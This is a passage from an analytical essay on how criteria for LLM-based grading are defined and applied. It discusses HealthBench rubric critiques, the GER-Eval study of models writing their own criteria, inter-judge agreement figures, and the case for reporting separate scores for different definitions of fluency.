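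Even narrow criteria can contain vague words. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example "does not overstate certainty", which leaves the grader to decide how much certainty is too much. Borgohain and Mariathas found slightly more disagreement among physicians on criteria that called for value judgments, but whether a criterion called for them, together with the lengths of the criterion and response, explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

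*GAPS* (2025) raises a different objection, that HealthBench gives no clear reason why one criterion is worth more points than another. Answer length may also affect scores, presumably because a longer answer has more chances to earn points. *InclusionMed* (2026) therefore reports length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions.

Criteria written for a single question leave out whatever their writer didn't foresee, such as a new kind of dangerous advice. They make scores hard to compare between questions, since 60% on an easy list of criteria may be worse than 40% on a hard one. They also help little with judging fluency, because what makes an answer fluent barely depends on the question.

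These three methods show that the second premise is too strong. People can fix a criterion by listing its parts, showing examples or deciding case by case, and judges then often match people better than when they are given only a definition. Neither these methods nor a general definition settles every case, so a criterion can be fixed more or less firmly.

### Criteria that models write themselves

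Language models can also write the criteria, which settles them before any person has read a text. *Learning to judge* mainly studies this approach, using a method called GER-Eval. Each of the five models received a task description, sometimes with sample inputs or with good and bad outputs. The model then wrote criteria, usually five to eight, each with a name, a definition and a scale, and used them to score texts.

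Models scored fairly consistently whether or not the prompt included examples. When each model used its own criteria, the average correlation between its scores with and without examples was 0.81 on SummEval and 0.78 on HelpSteer2, but 0.68 on USR and 0.56 on biomedical summaries.

This measure doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that models interpret their own criteria better than human ones. The correlation was higher with human-written criteria on three of the four datasets, and much higher on USR (0.93 against 0.68). Models applied their own criteria more consistently only on SummEval.

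Agreement between models depended heavily on the task. When different models scored chatbot replies using criteria written by Llama, alpha ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, with fluency the highest. On biomedical summaries, no criterion written by Llama or GPT-4o reached 0.2. Alpha for "accuracy" was 0.00 with Llama's version and 0.11 with GPT-4o's. Bunched scores could explain part of the low agreement on summaries, but the gap between the two tasks is very large.

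A model's scores also correlated more strongly across prompts than they did with people's scores. With SummEval's human-written criteria, the average correlation between a model's scores with examples and its scores without them was 0.71. The correlation between its scores without examples and the experts' scores was 0.38.

In GER-Eval, the models fixed their criteria before scoring began, yet they still couldn't apply them in the same way to biomedical summaries. Settling a criterion in advance therefore doesn't guarantee reliable scores, even if reliable scores require it, and the sceptic's argument fails to distinguish the two.

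### Whether each name needs one definition

Any single score needs a fixed criterion to be reliable, but it doesn't follow that a term such as "fluency" needs a single definition.

All nine developers in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted no hashtags among the listed items, but they didn't all mean the same thing. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one developer didn't want Nike on the list at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the symbol, which suited only the second developer. More grading wouldn't have helped the first developer, because every check EvalGen had generated for this rule was based on the same interpretation.

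Neither developer was wrong, and two checks with different names would have worked for both. Similarly, an evaluator could give the museum text 5 for "sentence correctness" and 2 for "flow". People who disagree about which of these is fluency could still agree on both scores.

Separate scores also show differences that a total hides. In Park and Han's data, the models' essays scored 18.35 points out of 100 higher than the students', and spelling and register accounted for 44.7% of that gap. The students did better on natural phrasing, which the totals don't show. Participants in Pan and colleagues' study also wanted results for each criterion, but the tool showed only how often each model won.

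A reasonable objection to using several definitions is that researchers could report whichever one makes their system look best. They can guard against this by choosing the definitions before they compare systems and reporting results for every definition. They can still learn from a pilot if it includes texts from every system and hides which system wrote each one.

Too many definitions would also be unhelpful, since a table with fifteen kinds of fluency would confuse most readers. A shared vocabulary such as QCET could help keep the number down. Someone choosing one system must still decide how much each score matters, but when the scores are separate, others can at least criticize that decision.

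The most serious difficulty is that separate labels don't guarantee separate or reliable measurements. A judge with a strong halo effect might give nearly the same score under every definition. The three readers scored the Korean essays separately for natural phrasing, but still ranked the students and the four models differently on it. For a criterion like that, publishing each reader's scores would be better than publishing an average that hides the disagreement.
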